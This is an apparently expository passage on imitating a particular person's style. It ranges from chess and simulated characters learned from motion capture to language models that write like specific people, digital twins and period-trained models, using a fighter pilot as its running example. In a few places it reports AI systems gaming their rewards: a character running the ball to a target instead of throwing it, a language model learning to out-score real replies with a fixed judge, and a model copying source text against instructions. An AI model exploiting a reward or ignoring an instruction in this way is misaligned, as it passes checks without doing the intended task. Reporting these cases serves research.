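Each pair had played only 25 to 131 real games, so even a perfect model would show some distance by chance. In Hanna's simulations, this chance distance was about 0.38 for the general model's openings and 0.32 for the second method's. Subtracting it from the measured distances leaves 0.17 and 0.12. The difference between the methods shrinks from about 0.11 to 0.05, so about half of the apparent improvement may come from the small samples.

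The eight grandmasters are all among the strongest players in the world, so their choice of opening reflects style more than strength. The tests of Maia and Maia-3 skip the opening because players know it by heart. This is sensible when measuring how people think during a game, but it leaves out one of a player's most recognisable habits.

The programs that copy grandmasters also can't resign or agree to a draw, so they play on when the real grandmasters would have stopped. A program that copied a pilot and had the same limitation would never break off a fight.

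## Simulated characters whose style reward is learned from recorded motion

Animators often want a simulated character to perform a task, such as crossing a room or kicking a ball, in the style of a particular person. A designer can usually write a reward for the task in a line or two, but style is much harder to put into a formula. Researchers in computer animation therefore learn a style reward from recordings of human movement and add it to the task reward.

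The characters are jointed bodies in a physics simulation. The policy sets a target angle for each joint about 30 times a second, and the simulator computes the resulting forces, so a character with a poor policy falls over.

### What hand-designed rewards produced

A character rewarded for moving forward or keeping a set speed can learn to walk, but it often waves its limbs or moves lopsidedly. *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) reports that designers have tried penalising effort and hard impacts, but these penalties take considerable insight to get right and often improve the gait only modestly.

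One of their tests shows how odd a high-scoring movement can be. A humanoid had to hit a target about three metres away with a ball, which was released from its hand at a fixed moment. When the reward depended only on the ball reaching the target, the character ran at the target with the ball instead of throwing it, and hit the target in 93% of trials. A character that was also rewarded for moving like a baseball pitcher threw the ball and hit the target 75% of the time. A character rewarded only for the pitching motion hit it 5% of the time.

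### Tracking one clip frame by frame

DeepMimic's reward is 0.7 times an imitation reward plus 0.3 times a task reward. The imitation reward compares the character at each step with the matching frame of one recorded clip, usually between half a second and five seconds long. It is a weighted sum of four terms, for joint angles (weight 0.65), joint speeds (0.1), the positions of the hands and feet (0.15) and the body's centre of mass (0.1). The term for hands and feet, for example, is exp(−40 × the sum of the squared distances in metres). If one hand is 10 cm out of place, this term falls from 1 to 0.67, and at 20 cm to 0.20.

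Training took about 40 million to 190 million steps per movement. Each attempt began at a random point in the clip, so the character could practise landing a backflip before it had learned to jump. Without these random starts, the character never learned the flip and made a small backward hop instead. The hop still scored 0.73 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.79 for a real backflip. The score is an average over frames, so it can stay high even when the character fails at the moment that defines the movement.

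The trained characters could cope with events that were not in the clip. The runner stayed upright after a forward push of 720 newtons lasting a fifth of a second, although nobody had pushed it during training. Training had still given the characters practice in recovering from trouble, which a behavioural clone does not get.

A character trained by frame-by-frame tracking, however, can't slow down or wait, because the policy's inputs include a clock that runs from 0 at the start of the clip to 1 at the end, always at the same speed. A pilot copied in this way could perform a recorded turn very accurately, but only with the recording's timing. Somebody also has to choose the clip. Peng and colleagues tried giving the character several clips and rewarding it for whichever one it matched best. This worked for five clips of walking and turning, but with movements as different as a front flip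 and a side flip, the character could end up learning only some of them.

### Rewarding the agent for fooling a discriminator

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, replaced the comparison with a particular frame by a neural network called a *discriminator*, which learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's. Their method, known as GAIL, repeats three steps:

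1. The current policy acts in the simulator, and the program records each situation with the action taken in it.
2. The discriminator trains on these pairs and on the demonstrator's pairs. Its output D(s, a) estimates the probability that a pair came from the demonstrator.
3. The policy takes a small reinforcement learning step with the reward −log(1 − D(s, a)), which is high for pairs that the discriminator attributes to the demonstrator.

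The method brings the agent's *occupancy measure* close to the demonstrator's. For a policy π, this is

ρ(s, a) = π(a|s) · Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s),

where the sum runs over all time steps t and γ is the discount factor. It describes how often the agent gets into each situation and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less. With an ideal discriminator, the method minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures. Each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so a perfect match would reproduce the demonstrator's policy, including its errors and its randomness.

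This would keep our pilot's habit of pressing the attack in 70% of neutral positions. Suppose the agent reaches these positions as often as he does. An ideal discriminator's output for an action is then the pilot's rate of choosing it, divided by the sum of his rate and the agent's. The rewards are:

| How often the agent presses | Reward for pressing | Reward for disengaging |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.88 | 0.47 |
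| 70% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.58 | 1.39 |

The agent gains by shifting towards whichever action, pressing or disengaging, it takes too rarely. When it presses 70% of the time, the two actions earn the same reward, as they must under any Markov reward that makes a mixture optimal. The agent stays near 70% because the discriminator keeps learning, which changes the reward to oppose any drift. If the discriminator were frozen at that point, the agent could drift to any other split without losing reward.

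Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine simulated control tasks, with trained agents as the demonstrators. On the hardest task, making a humanoid walk, the method matched the demonstrator's performance with every amount of data they tried, while behavioural cloning never got above 60% of it. Cloning did better on one simple task, reaching for a point with an arm. The scores measure how well each agent performed the task, not how closely it copied the demonstrator's behaviour.

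GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of simulated practice, about as much as it took to train the demonstrators from their true reward. Unlike DAgger, it needs no further input from the demonstrator during training, because the agent learns by trial and error to return to situations like those in the demonstrations.

### Adversarial Motion Priors

A recording of a person walking shows the positions of the limbs but not the forces in the muscles, so it contains no actions for GAIL to compare. In *AMP* (*Adversarial Motion Priors*), Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021) therefore trained the discriminator on *state transitions*, which are pairs of the character's consecutive states. Such a method could learn a pilot's style from a track of the aircraft's movements, even if nobody had recorded the controls.

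The discriminator receives the speed and rotation of the pelvis, the angle and speed of each joint, and the positions of the hands and feet relative to the body. It receives no information about the task, so one set of clips can define a style for many tasks. The choice of features matters a lot. Without the joint speeds, a character meant to learn a roll tended to hold a fixed pose on the ground.

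Training pushes the discriminator's output D towards 1 for recorded transitions and −1 for the character's own. The style reward is

r_style = max[0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²].

An output of 1 gives the full reward of 1, and −1 gives no reward. If a transition is equally common in both sets, the ideal output is 0, which gives a reward of 0.75. Training also penalises the discriminator if its output changes sharply in response to small changes in recorded motion. Peng and colleagues found this penalty crucial, because without it movement quality fluctuated widely during training.

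The character's total reward at each step is

r = w_task · r_task + w_style · r_style,

with both weights at 0.5 in all of their experiments with tasks. The largest set of recordings had 56 clips of eight people walking, jogging and running, 434 seconds in all. The smallest set for a humanoid's gait at a task was a single clip of 18.3 seconds of someone shambling like a zombie. Each policy needed 100 to 300 million steps of practice, which at 30 steps a second is 39 to 116 days of continuous movement. The computation took 30 to 140 hours on 16 processor cores.

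With the large set, the character walked at a target speed of 1 metre per second, jogged at about 2.5 and ran at about 4.5, although nobody had labelled the clips or specified when it should change gait. After training on separate recordings of walking and punching, it could also combine the two, walking up to a target and punching it.

The zombie style is the closest example of an imperfect style. On a scale from 0 to 1, the character scored 0.60 for dribbling a football to a target when it moved like a zombie, compared with 0.78 when it moved like an ordinary person. Its score for reaching a location also fell, from 0.63 to 0.50. Copying a poor dribbler faithfully requires some loss of performance like this.

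For a direct comparison with tracking, Peng and colleagues removed the task and had the character imitate one clip at a time. They measured how far its joints were from those in the clip, on average:

| Movement | Length of clip | DeepMimic's tracking | AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 1.30 s | 1.8 cm | 3.0 cm |
| Run | 0.80 s | 2.8 cm | 7.5 cm |
| Backflip | 1.75 s | 7.6 cm | 15.0 cm |
| Side flip | 2.44 s | 19.1 cm | 12.4 cm |
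| Front flip | 1.65 s | 27.8 cm | 42.5 cm |

Tracking was more accurate for 18 of the 20 movements. Peng and colleagues still call the quality comparable, which seems fair for most movements but not for the front flip, where the AMP character learned to shuffle forwards without flipping. They also stretched and compressed time to line up each pair of movements before measuring. That is reasonable when a character may choose its own pace, but it hides differences in timing, which can be a large part of a person's style.

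### Trading speed for likeness

Suppose all the recordings show a person walking at 1 metre per second and the task is to move at 3. Peng and colleagues' reward for speed is exp(−0.25(v* − v)²), where v* is the target speed and v the actual speed. To keep the example simple, let the style reward be fixed and have the same shape, centred on the recorded speed, so that it equals exp(−0.25(v − 1)²). The best speed then depends on the weights:

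| Task weight | Style weight | Best speed | Task reward | Style reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 m/s | 0.44 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 m/s | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.8 m/s | 0.99 | 0.44 |

The compromise is smooth here because the two speeds are fairly close. If the target is 5 metres per second, the character does best by satisfying one reward and giving up most of the other. Its best speed jumps from about 1.1 metres per second at a task weight of 0.49 to about 4.9 at 0.51. Adjustable weights can cause the same kind of sudden reversal in a hand-designed reward.

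In the experiments, characters trained with only walking clips never ran, however high the target speed. They scored 0.46 for following target speeds between 1 and 5 metres per second, while characters trained with the full set of clips scored 0.90.

Adding a task reward would also move the agent away from the pilot's 70% rate of pressing. If the task reward is the chance of winning (0.60 for pressing and 0.50 for disengaging) and the style reward is GAIL's, then with equal weights the two actions become equally attractive when the agent presses 74% of the time. With a task weight of 0.8 and a style weight of 0.2, this happens at 83%. The agent still disengages sometimes, as a chess program anchored to human play keeps human habits, but not at the pilot's rate. If the only aim is a faithful copy, the best task weight may be zero, provided the recordings contain enough of the pilot's fights.

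### Collapse and conflict

Peng and colleagues warn that AMP is prone to *mode collapse*, in which a policy given many different movements imitates only a few of them. Matching the occupancy measures exactly would prevent this, but real discriminators are imperfect, and the task reward also pulls the agent away from an exact match. A policy trained to copy a pilot who used twenty manoeuvres could collapse to two or three favourites. Each would look authentic, so a judge would need to watch many fights to notice that the rest were missing.

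The task and the style can also conflict because the discriminator scores movement without regard to the situation. Mo, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* that a person walks to something nearby and runs to something far away, yet AMP treats both movements as equally good examples in both cases. AMP also favours whatever is common in the recordings. When the researchers repeated the walking clips 20 times in the data, the character's total reward for reaching a target fell 11.5%, from 408 to 361.

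The remedy is a second network that learns which recorded movements suit which situation. It gives more weight to recordings that resemble moments in the character's own practice that went better than expected. The total for reaching a target rose from 408 to 467, and the total for steering at a commanded speed and direction rose from 299 to 480. With the walking clips repeated 20 times, the total fell by only 1.9%.

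Mo and colleagues did not directly evaluate the quality of the motion, so these gains in performance don't show that the characters still moved like the people in the recordings. The remedy may even be harmful when the goal is to copy one person. If a pilot used a climbing turn where a dive would have served him better, a method that favours what works will give less weight to the climbing turn there, and the agent would use the pilot's manoeuvres better than he did.

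### Style rewards that stay fixed

An AMP discriminator trains together with one policy, and designers normally train a new discriminator for each task. In *SMP*, Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) build a reusable style reward from a *diffusion model*, which learns to generate data by reversing a process that gradually turns the data into random noise (*PARC*, 2025).

For SMP, the designers first train a network to predict the noise added to recorded movements, then freeze it. While the character practises, the program adds noise to its movement and the network predicts that noise. The network predicts well for movements like those it trained on, so a small error gives a high style reward. Mu and colleagues report motion quality comparable to that of the best adversarial methods. In Mo and colleagues' tests, SMP scored a higher total than AMP on four of five tasks (for example, 496 against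 299 for steering) but a lower one for reaching a target (376 against 408).

A fixed reward is convenient, but without a suitable entropy bonus it probably can't hold a pilot at 70%, because it pushes the agent to settle on the highest-scoring movement, which tends to be the most typical one.

Other recent systems use diffusion models to generate movement. According to *NaP-Control* (2026), controllers that steer such a model while the character is moving have to repeat a calculation that takes a lot of computing, which makes them slow and sometimes unstable. Its method uses a trained diffusion policy as a guide to smooth, natural actions. *Walk Like This* (2026) lets a user set a character's speed and supply a short clip of the desired style. The system can imitate styles that were not in its training data, including some from ordinary video. It learns mostly from people other than the one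 it imitates, as Maia4All does when it copies a chess player.

Engineers also use AMP to train physical humanoid robots. Mo and colleagues took all their measurements in simulation, including some with a model of the G1 humanoid robot, where their remedy improved results on all five tasks. A robot's joints and weight differ from a person's, so some recorded transitions may be physically impossible for it. Peng and colleagues had the same problem with their simulated characters but found that the discriminator was still a useful guide.

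### From a gait to a pilot's flying

DeepMimic's experiments with a different body suggest that a pilot would need retraining to fly an unfamiliar aircraft. Peng and colleagues used their humanoid's running policy to control a simulated Atlas robot, which is almost four times as heavy, and the robot scored 0.013 out of 1. A new policy trained on the robot with the same clip scored 0.846. For a backflip, the original policy scored 0.014 and the retrained one 0.630. A new policy also learned a spinning kick under the moon's gravity, scoring 0.792.

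The reward therefore carried over to the new body, although the policy did not. A designer could likewise keep a reward for flying like the pilot and retrain the agent in each new aircraft. Copying the clip to Atlas was easy because both bodies have knees and elbows that bend in the same way. Aircraft also roll and climb in the same way, but a slower fighter can't turn as tightly, so a discriminator trained on the old aircraft would classify even the best imitation as fake. A better reward would describe the flying in relative terms, such as the share of the aircraft's maximum turn rate that the pilot used. This assumes that he would have used the same share in any aircraft.

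The style reward also doesn't capture why the pilot makes his decisions. In the slower aircraft, where disengaging wins only 30% of the time, an agent trained only on a style reward from the old recordings would still press the attack 70% of the time, as a pilot acting from habit would. Adding an equally weighted reward for winning would raise this to about 80%. We can't tell from the old recordings whether either figure is right.

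Tactics are harder to reproduce than manoeuvres because they take longer. AMP's discriminator receives two states a thirtieth of a second apart. This is enough to recognise a limp, which affects nearly every step, and may be enough to recognise a pilot's jerky way of rolling. But no two neighbouring frames can show whether he broke off a fight after 40 seconds because he was worried about fuel, so an agent could match his flying from second to second and still use tactics he never would have.

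A discriminator could look at longer stretches, but each recording would then supply far fewer examples. The 434 seconds of walking and running contain about 13,000 transitions. The same length of combat recordings would contain only seven one-minute fights, which a neural network could easily memorise. The discriminator would also have to observe the opponent, because a break to the left means little without the enemy's position. It might then reject a faithful copy because the new opponent flew differently from those in the recordings.

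A learned style reward is therefore best suited to copying how a pilot carries out a manoeuvre, because even a short recording contains many examples of this. The manoeuvre itself can be chosen separately. Peng and colleagues trained one DeepMimic policy to perform whichever of four flips a user selected, and it learned to move between them in any order. In a copy of a pilot, a handwritten rule could choose the manoeuvre, as it could with policies trained on designed rewards.

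## Language models that write or answer like a particular person

A language model is also a policy. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next word or piece of a word, which the model chooses at random according to a probability for each option. It first learns these probabilities by predicting the next word in a very large collection of books, web pages and conversations. This is behavioural cloning with millions of demonstrators, and it alone lets the model imitate many kinds of writer.

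The three ways of copying a pilot all have counterparts here:

- **Written description.** The *prompt*, which is the text the model receives before it answers, describes the person and often includes samples of their writing. The model itself stays the same.
- **Examples.** *Fine-tuning* continues the original training on the person's own texts, which changes the model so that it gives those texts a higher probability.
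- **Reward.** The model writes several candidate replies, a judge scores how much each resembles the person's, and reinforcement learning makes the better ones more likely.

### Why a pleasing model loses a personal voice

Before releasing a language model, companies usually train it further by reinforcement learning, with a reward learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. A KL penalty commonly keeps the model close to its earlier probabilities. The new probability of a reply is then proportional to its old probability times exp(score/λ), the same formula as in anchored chess search.

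Suppose a man turns down invitations bluntly 70% of the time and politely 30% of the time, and a model has learned this. If the polite reply scores 1 point higher and λ is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of a polite reply by e², or about 7.4. The model then declines politely 76% of the time. Digressions, bad jokes and factual mistakes also become rarer, because raters looking for a good answer have no reason to reward them. A user can ask for bluntness in the prompt, but the prompt has to counteract this training.

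In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked several models to reply as specific people who had chatted with an AI assistant or posted on Reddit. GPT-5 was hardly more convincing than an untuned model with 8 billion parameters. GPT-5's replies were long and full of qualifications, like an assistant's.

Prompted models also have styles of their own. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) found that their imitations form clusters that differ from human writing and from each other. One model sometimes reused passages of the source text despite an instruction not to copy. A simple measure of likeness would reward copying, so the paper recommends also checking for copied text.

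### Imitating novelists

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared description and examples as ways to imitate an author, and compared both with skilled human imitators. The study used 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. The prompt for each author contained 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of another passage by that author. The task was to write the summarised passage in the author's style, in up to 450 words.

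Twenty-eight writers from leading American creative writing programmes wrote 150 excerpts, three for each author they imitated. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were given the same prompts.

For fine-tuning, the researchers bought the books of 30 of the living authors and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. They used GPT-4o to summarise each passage, then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to produce the passages from the summaries. They left the test passages out of this training. Each fine-tuned model wrote one excerpt, which readers compared with all three human versions.

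The judges were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers. They compared a human excerpt with an AI one without knowing which was which. When judging style, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the closer imitation.

| Readers and question | Prompted AI: odds ratio | Prompted AI: chosen | Fine-tuned AI: odds ratio | Fine-tuned AI: chosen |
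|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Experts, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

The odds ratio here is the odds of choosing the AI excerpt divided by the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the AI excerpt 74% of the time, the ratio is (0.74/0.26) ÷ (0.26/0.74), or about 8. A ratio of 8 therefore means readers chose the AI excerpt about three times as often as the human one. We calculated the percentages for prompted AI from the odds ratios in the same way.

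Fine-tuning reversed the experts' verdict on both questions. On style, readers preferred the AI excerpt more than half the time for 29 of the 30 authors. The amount of training text made little difference, although it ranged from two books by Tony Tulathimutte to 22 by Haruki Murakami. An AI-writing detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Clichés explained about 16% of the link between the detector's score and the experts' dislike of prompted excerpts, but almost none of that link after fine-tuning.

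The study shows that examples can work much better than a long description, but it is a limited test of fidelity. The AI's excerpts were compared with those of other imitators, so one could win by being closer to Rushdie than a student's attempt while still being easy to distinguish from Rushdie's own writing. The fine-tuned models had also trained on whole books, whereas the human writers had 20 excerpts and their own earlier reading. Each author's result depends on a single AI excerpt. Because the summary supplied the events, the test reveals little about what an author would choose to write about or how they would structure a novel.

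GPT-4o also corrected the grammar, spelling and "any other awkward construction" in the fine-tuned models' excerpts before anyone judged them. This is the clean-up effect applied on purpose, and it would damage an imitation of a writer whose style includes awkward constructions.

General readers often disagreed with each other about style. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, their agreement was 0.26 for the fine-tuned excerpts, compared with 0.54 among the experts. Someone judging a copy of a particular writer should probably give more weight to the experts.

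### Agents built from interviews

Other researchers try to predict what a person would answer, regardless of how they would word it. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 Americans and had an AI interviewer question each of them for two hours about their lives and opinions. To simulate a participant, they put the whole interview transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person.

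Participants and agents then answered the same 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. They also took a personality test, played five economic games and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later the participants did all of this again.

On the survey, the agents gave the participant's exact answer 68.85% of the time. The participants repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time, so the agents' *normalised accuracy* was 68.85/81.25, or 0.85. Agents given only a person's age, gender, race and politics scored 0.71, and those given a short self-description scored 0.70.

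Dividing a model's accuracy by the person's own consistency is sensible, because a model shouldn't be penalised for failing to predict a change of mind. But the result can exceed 1. A model that always presses the attack matches our pilot's choices 70% of the time, while he matches his own only 58% of the time, so its normalised accuracy would be 0.70/0.58, or 1.21.

The agents needed little of the interview. They still scored 0.79 with 80% of each transcript removed at random, and 0.83 when bullet-point summaries replaced the transcripts, which removed the participant's way of speaking. So the agents were using facts about the participants' lives and opinions much more than how they spoke. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) therefore describes the 85% as fidelity on questionnaires, and notes that nobody tested whether the agents could pass for the participants in conversation, let alone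 to people who knew them well.

### Whether a digital twin predicts the person or the average

Companies sell such agents as *digital twins*, language models that stand in for real individuals. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gave them a much harder test. Each twin received one participant's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The participants and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from political news to hiring by algorithm.

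Accuracy was 1 minus the average error as a share of the answer scale. For each outcome, the researchers also measured the correlation, across people, between each person's answer and their twin's.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
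| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Knowing 500 answers hardly improved accuracy, and a correlation of 0.2 is weak. Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations, but they calculated them across questions for each person. An invented example shows how much this matters. Anna and Ben answer three questions on a scale from 1 to 7, and their twins give identical answers:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
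|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Both twins | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Each twin's answers have a correlation of 1 with its person's answers across questions and are 89% accurate. But the twins can't help anyone tell Anna from Ben, because they have learned only which questions usually get high answers.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) found in *Item-Mean Surrogates* that this explains much of the success such studies report. They reanalysed four public datasets, including the one from the 19 studies. In all four, using the other participants' average answer to predict each person's answer was more accurate than using the language model's prediction for that person.

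They then asked whether people's departures from the average were predictable. In a dataset where people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, 61% of the variance in these departures was stable. Only 6 of those 61 percentage points came from a general tendency to answer high or low, and the other 55 were specific to particular questions, as when a person likes jazz more than most people do but coriander less. The twins recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%.

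Fine-tuning on human answers did not solve the problem, because it made the twins' answers vary almost as much as people's but assigned them to the wrong people. In the 19 studies, the spread of the twins' answers rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%, but the question-specific part of the departures that the twins captured fell from 4.3 percentage points of the variance to 1.7. A squadron of simulated pilots could likewise have the right mix of bold and cautious flying, but with the habits assigned to the wrong pilots.

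A revised version of the interview study, now titled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, reports more favourable results. Park and colleagues used a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gave it both the interviews and survey answers. In a test with 200 participants, each simulation matched its own participant 73% of the time and matched a simulation given no personal information 64% of the time. Simulations given only demographics matched their own participants less often (61%) than they matched the simulation with no personal information (75%).

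The better model may explain part of this, but the questions also differed. The interviews directly stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and contained enough to infer the answer to another four in ten. The 19 studies used new material that often had little connection to participants' earlier answers. Ahn and colleagues found a similar contrast within one dataset, where the twins captured 13.4 points of the variance on questions about policies that participants supported and 0.4 points on the rest. A twin works best when its description bears directly on the question. For a historical pilot, letters about fear and duty may therefore be of little use in predicting how far he followed a damaged enemy.

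### Twins that are too rational

The economic games test behaviour instead of opinion, and even the revised simulations did poorly on them. Their average error was 0.27 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the information they were given about the person. Predicting the average choice for everybody gave an error of 0.28, and participants' own second attempts differed from their first by 0.21. A fine-tuned model reached 0.24 by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

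Park and colleagues measured eight distortions in the simulated answers. Adding interviews and surveys reduced seven by about half but did not reduce *hyper-rationality*, a tendency to choose what a well-informed, calculating person would choose. Fine-tuning produced the opposite fault, and the simulations gave away too much.

Peng, Gui and colleagues found the same tendency. When questions had a correct answer, the twins tended to give it even if the people they were modelled on did not. The twins also failed to reproduce two well-known irrational effects in how people choose between products. In a new experiment, they did not share people's tendency to stick with a preselected option, but they showed it strongly in a classic experiment on the same effect, probably because their training data included descriptions of that experiment.

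The twin makes well-known errors found in textbooks but misses the person's own, which is a serious weakness in a copy of an imperfect person. A simulated pilot built this way might make the mistakes that histories of the war commonly describe but judge range perfectly, even if the real pilot did not.

### Rewarding a model for passing as someone

Wang and colleagues tried to train likeness directly. They started with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and fine-tuned it on real people's messages. Reinforcement learning then continued from this point with one of three rewards:

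- The similarity reward came from a judge that scored how well the reply covered what the person had actually said.
- The log-probability reward was higher when the model's private reasoning made the person's actual reply more probable.
- The Turing reward, named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human, came from a judge that saw the person's earlier messages, the real reply and the model's reply.

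For the Turing reward, the judge, a larger language model, gave a score s from 1 (the real reply is clearly the person's) to 7 (the model's reply looks like the real one). The reward was

r = (min(s, 5) − 1)/6.

A score of 4, meaning the judge is undecided, earns a reward of 0.50, and scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earn 0.67. Wang and colleagues capped the reward because in early trials the model learned to write replies that the judge rated as more human than the real ones. The judge stayed fixed while the model trained, unlike the discriminator in adversarial imitation.

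Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as a separate judge, found the model with the Turing reward the most convincing in both settings. The researchers also showed 360 people a user's history with one real reply and one imitation, and asked which was real. The table gives the share of choices that went to the imitation, with 600 choices behind each figure:

| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 49% | 41% |
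| Examples, then similarity reward | 50% | 52% |
| Examples, then Turing reward | 57% | 50% |

If the aim is fidelity, the ideal result is 50%, because people should pick a perfect copy as often as the original. Wang and colleagues count the 57% as a success for the Turing reward, but it means that people picked the imitation somewhat more often than the real user, with a margin of error of 5 points. The imitation may have shown the user's typical traits more regularly than the user did, as a caricature does. On chat, the model that learned only from examples was already at 49%.

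On Reddit, the extra reward clearly helped, and both kinds of reward brought the rate at which judges chose the imitation close to 50%. But these figures depend on how good the judges were. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generally identified the real reply at least as accurately as the human judges, so some results near 50% may reflect careless reading by the humans. The human judges were also strangers who knew the user only from a few messages.

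Wang and colleagues added all three rewards to examples, so their experiment doesn't show that a reward can replace examples. It also doesn't establish which reward is best. They found the log-probability reward weaker than the other two, but they mention a 2026 study by Gandhi and colleagues in which it beat rewards from a judge. Gandhi and colleagues were predicting dialogue in general, not particular people, and their method had an extra term for learning from examples. Wang and colleagues left that term out.

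### Rewarding the reasons behind a reply

A reply can match a person's wording without reflecting the reasons behind it, so *HumanLM* (2026) also rewards a model for inferring the person's stance, emotions, beliefs, values and goals. Averaged over six kinds of text, its replies scored 45.7 for similarity to the real ones, compared with 43.7 for reinforcement learning without these states and 42.5 for the untrained model. The gain is modest. Because a language model supplied the scores used as rewards, the inferred states may not be the ones the person had.

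*MIMESIS* (2026) uses better evidence for part of its training data, pairing people's messages with their own explanations of why they sent them. The model learns to produce the reason before the message, and is then trained further with reinforcement learning. A pilot's memoirs could serve the same purpose if they explain particular decisions, though he would have written them long afterwards.

Another method uses the reward to improve a written description. In *Who Am I?* (2026), a program writes a profile of a student from past tutoring sessions and receives a higher reward when the profile makes the student's real messages more probable. In one example, the improved profile included phrases such as "i dont understand" and the observation that the student rarely asked for information. The average log probability rose from −2.056 to −1.953. If this is an average per token (a word or part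 of a word), each token became about 11% more probable on average. This method would suit imitating a historical figure, because a historian could read the profile and correct it.

Rewards for staying on task are especially easy to exploit. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) trains simulated users who need help with something, and rewards them for mentioning everything on their list. A simulated user could earn this reward by reciting the whole list in the first message, which few real people would do. The paper therefore adds a reward for fooling a discriminator trained to recognise real users, and another for ending the conversation at the right time. It uses a trained discriminator because earlier research found that ordinary language models, when simply asked, were poor at telling real users' text from AI text. That finding is also a reason for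 caution about Wang and colleagues' judge.

### Writers of the past

When a person died a century ago and can't be interviewed, the easiest approach is to give a modern language model any surviving letters as samples and ask it to play that person. But the model has also been trained on text about later events, which can affect what it writes. A model playing a pilot in 1917 may avoid mentioning the Second World War and still write as if the pilot knew his side would lose the first one.

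*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a modern model to act as if its knowledge ended earlier doesn't reliably remove its knowledge of later events. Later knowledge leaks most when the question mentions only something that led to the later event, because the question then contains no cue to leave that event out. *TimeCapsule* (2026) compares modern models playing Victorians to "costume drama", because they use period language but keep present-day assumptions.

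Fine-tuning a model on old texts improves its period language, but may not be enough. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuned output fooled an automated judge, but human readers could still tell it from real historical prose. They tentatively conclude that a model may have to be trained on period texts from the start.

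Several groups have built such models:

| Model | Training text | Size |
|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsule | 1800 to 1875 | Not compared here |
| TypewriterLM | Up to 1913 | 7.24 billion parameters |
| Talkie | Before 1930 | 13 billion parameters |

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested TypewriterLM by measuring the probability the model assigned to descriptions of events from different years. It assigned lower probabilities to events after 1913, while a modern model of similar size assigned about the same probability to events from every period. The 1913 cut-off therefore seems to work, at least for explicitly described events.

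Later knowledge can still get into a period model while it is being prepared. The old texts exist on paper, and modern programs that read scanned pages sometimes insert present-day facts, so Talkie's developers used conventional text recognition. Later knowledge can also get in when the model is taught to hold a conversation, because some developers use a modern language model to supervise this stage.

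Neither of the larger models has a convenient cut-off for imitating a First World War pilot. TypewriterLM's training text ends before fighter aircraft existed, and Talkie's includes a decade of memoirs and histories by people who knew how the war had ended. A model with a 1917 cut-off would fit better, but it would have less text about air combat than Talkie, and wartime newspapers were censored.

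Even with a perfect cut-off, a model would write in the manner of a period rather than of a particular person, much as the Go program that takes a year as an input plays like an average professional of that year. The people who published books and newspapers were also not typical of the population. *Chronologic* (2026) tests whether models can answer as, for example, an American fashion writer of the 1870s, and deliberately leaves out named individuals. It warns that models trained on the past may still have difficulty writing from any specific point of view.

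A researcher could take a language model trained on text from a pilot's era and fine-tune it on his letters. Its output might show how he would have described a fight to his mother, including his spelling, favourite jokes and what he left out. It would be weak evidence about how he flew, because the letters contain hardly any of the decisions he made in the air.

### Manner without competence

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined a cheap method that many developers were then using to catch up with ChatGPT, which was to fine-tune weaker open models on its answers. The resulting models copied ChatGPT's style and persona and became better at following instructions, but they improved much less at factual accuracy, programming and problem solving. Paid raters had trouble noticing this gap because the answers sounded as confident as ChatGPT's.

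The models of 2023 were much weaker than today's, so the size of that gap is out of date, but the reason for it still applies. A model can learn tone and layout from a modest number of examples because they appear in every answer. Knowledge is spread over a vast number of separate facts, and a few thousand answers contain only a small part of it. Answers also show the solution to a problem, but not necessarily the steps that led to it.

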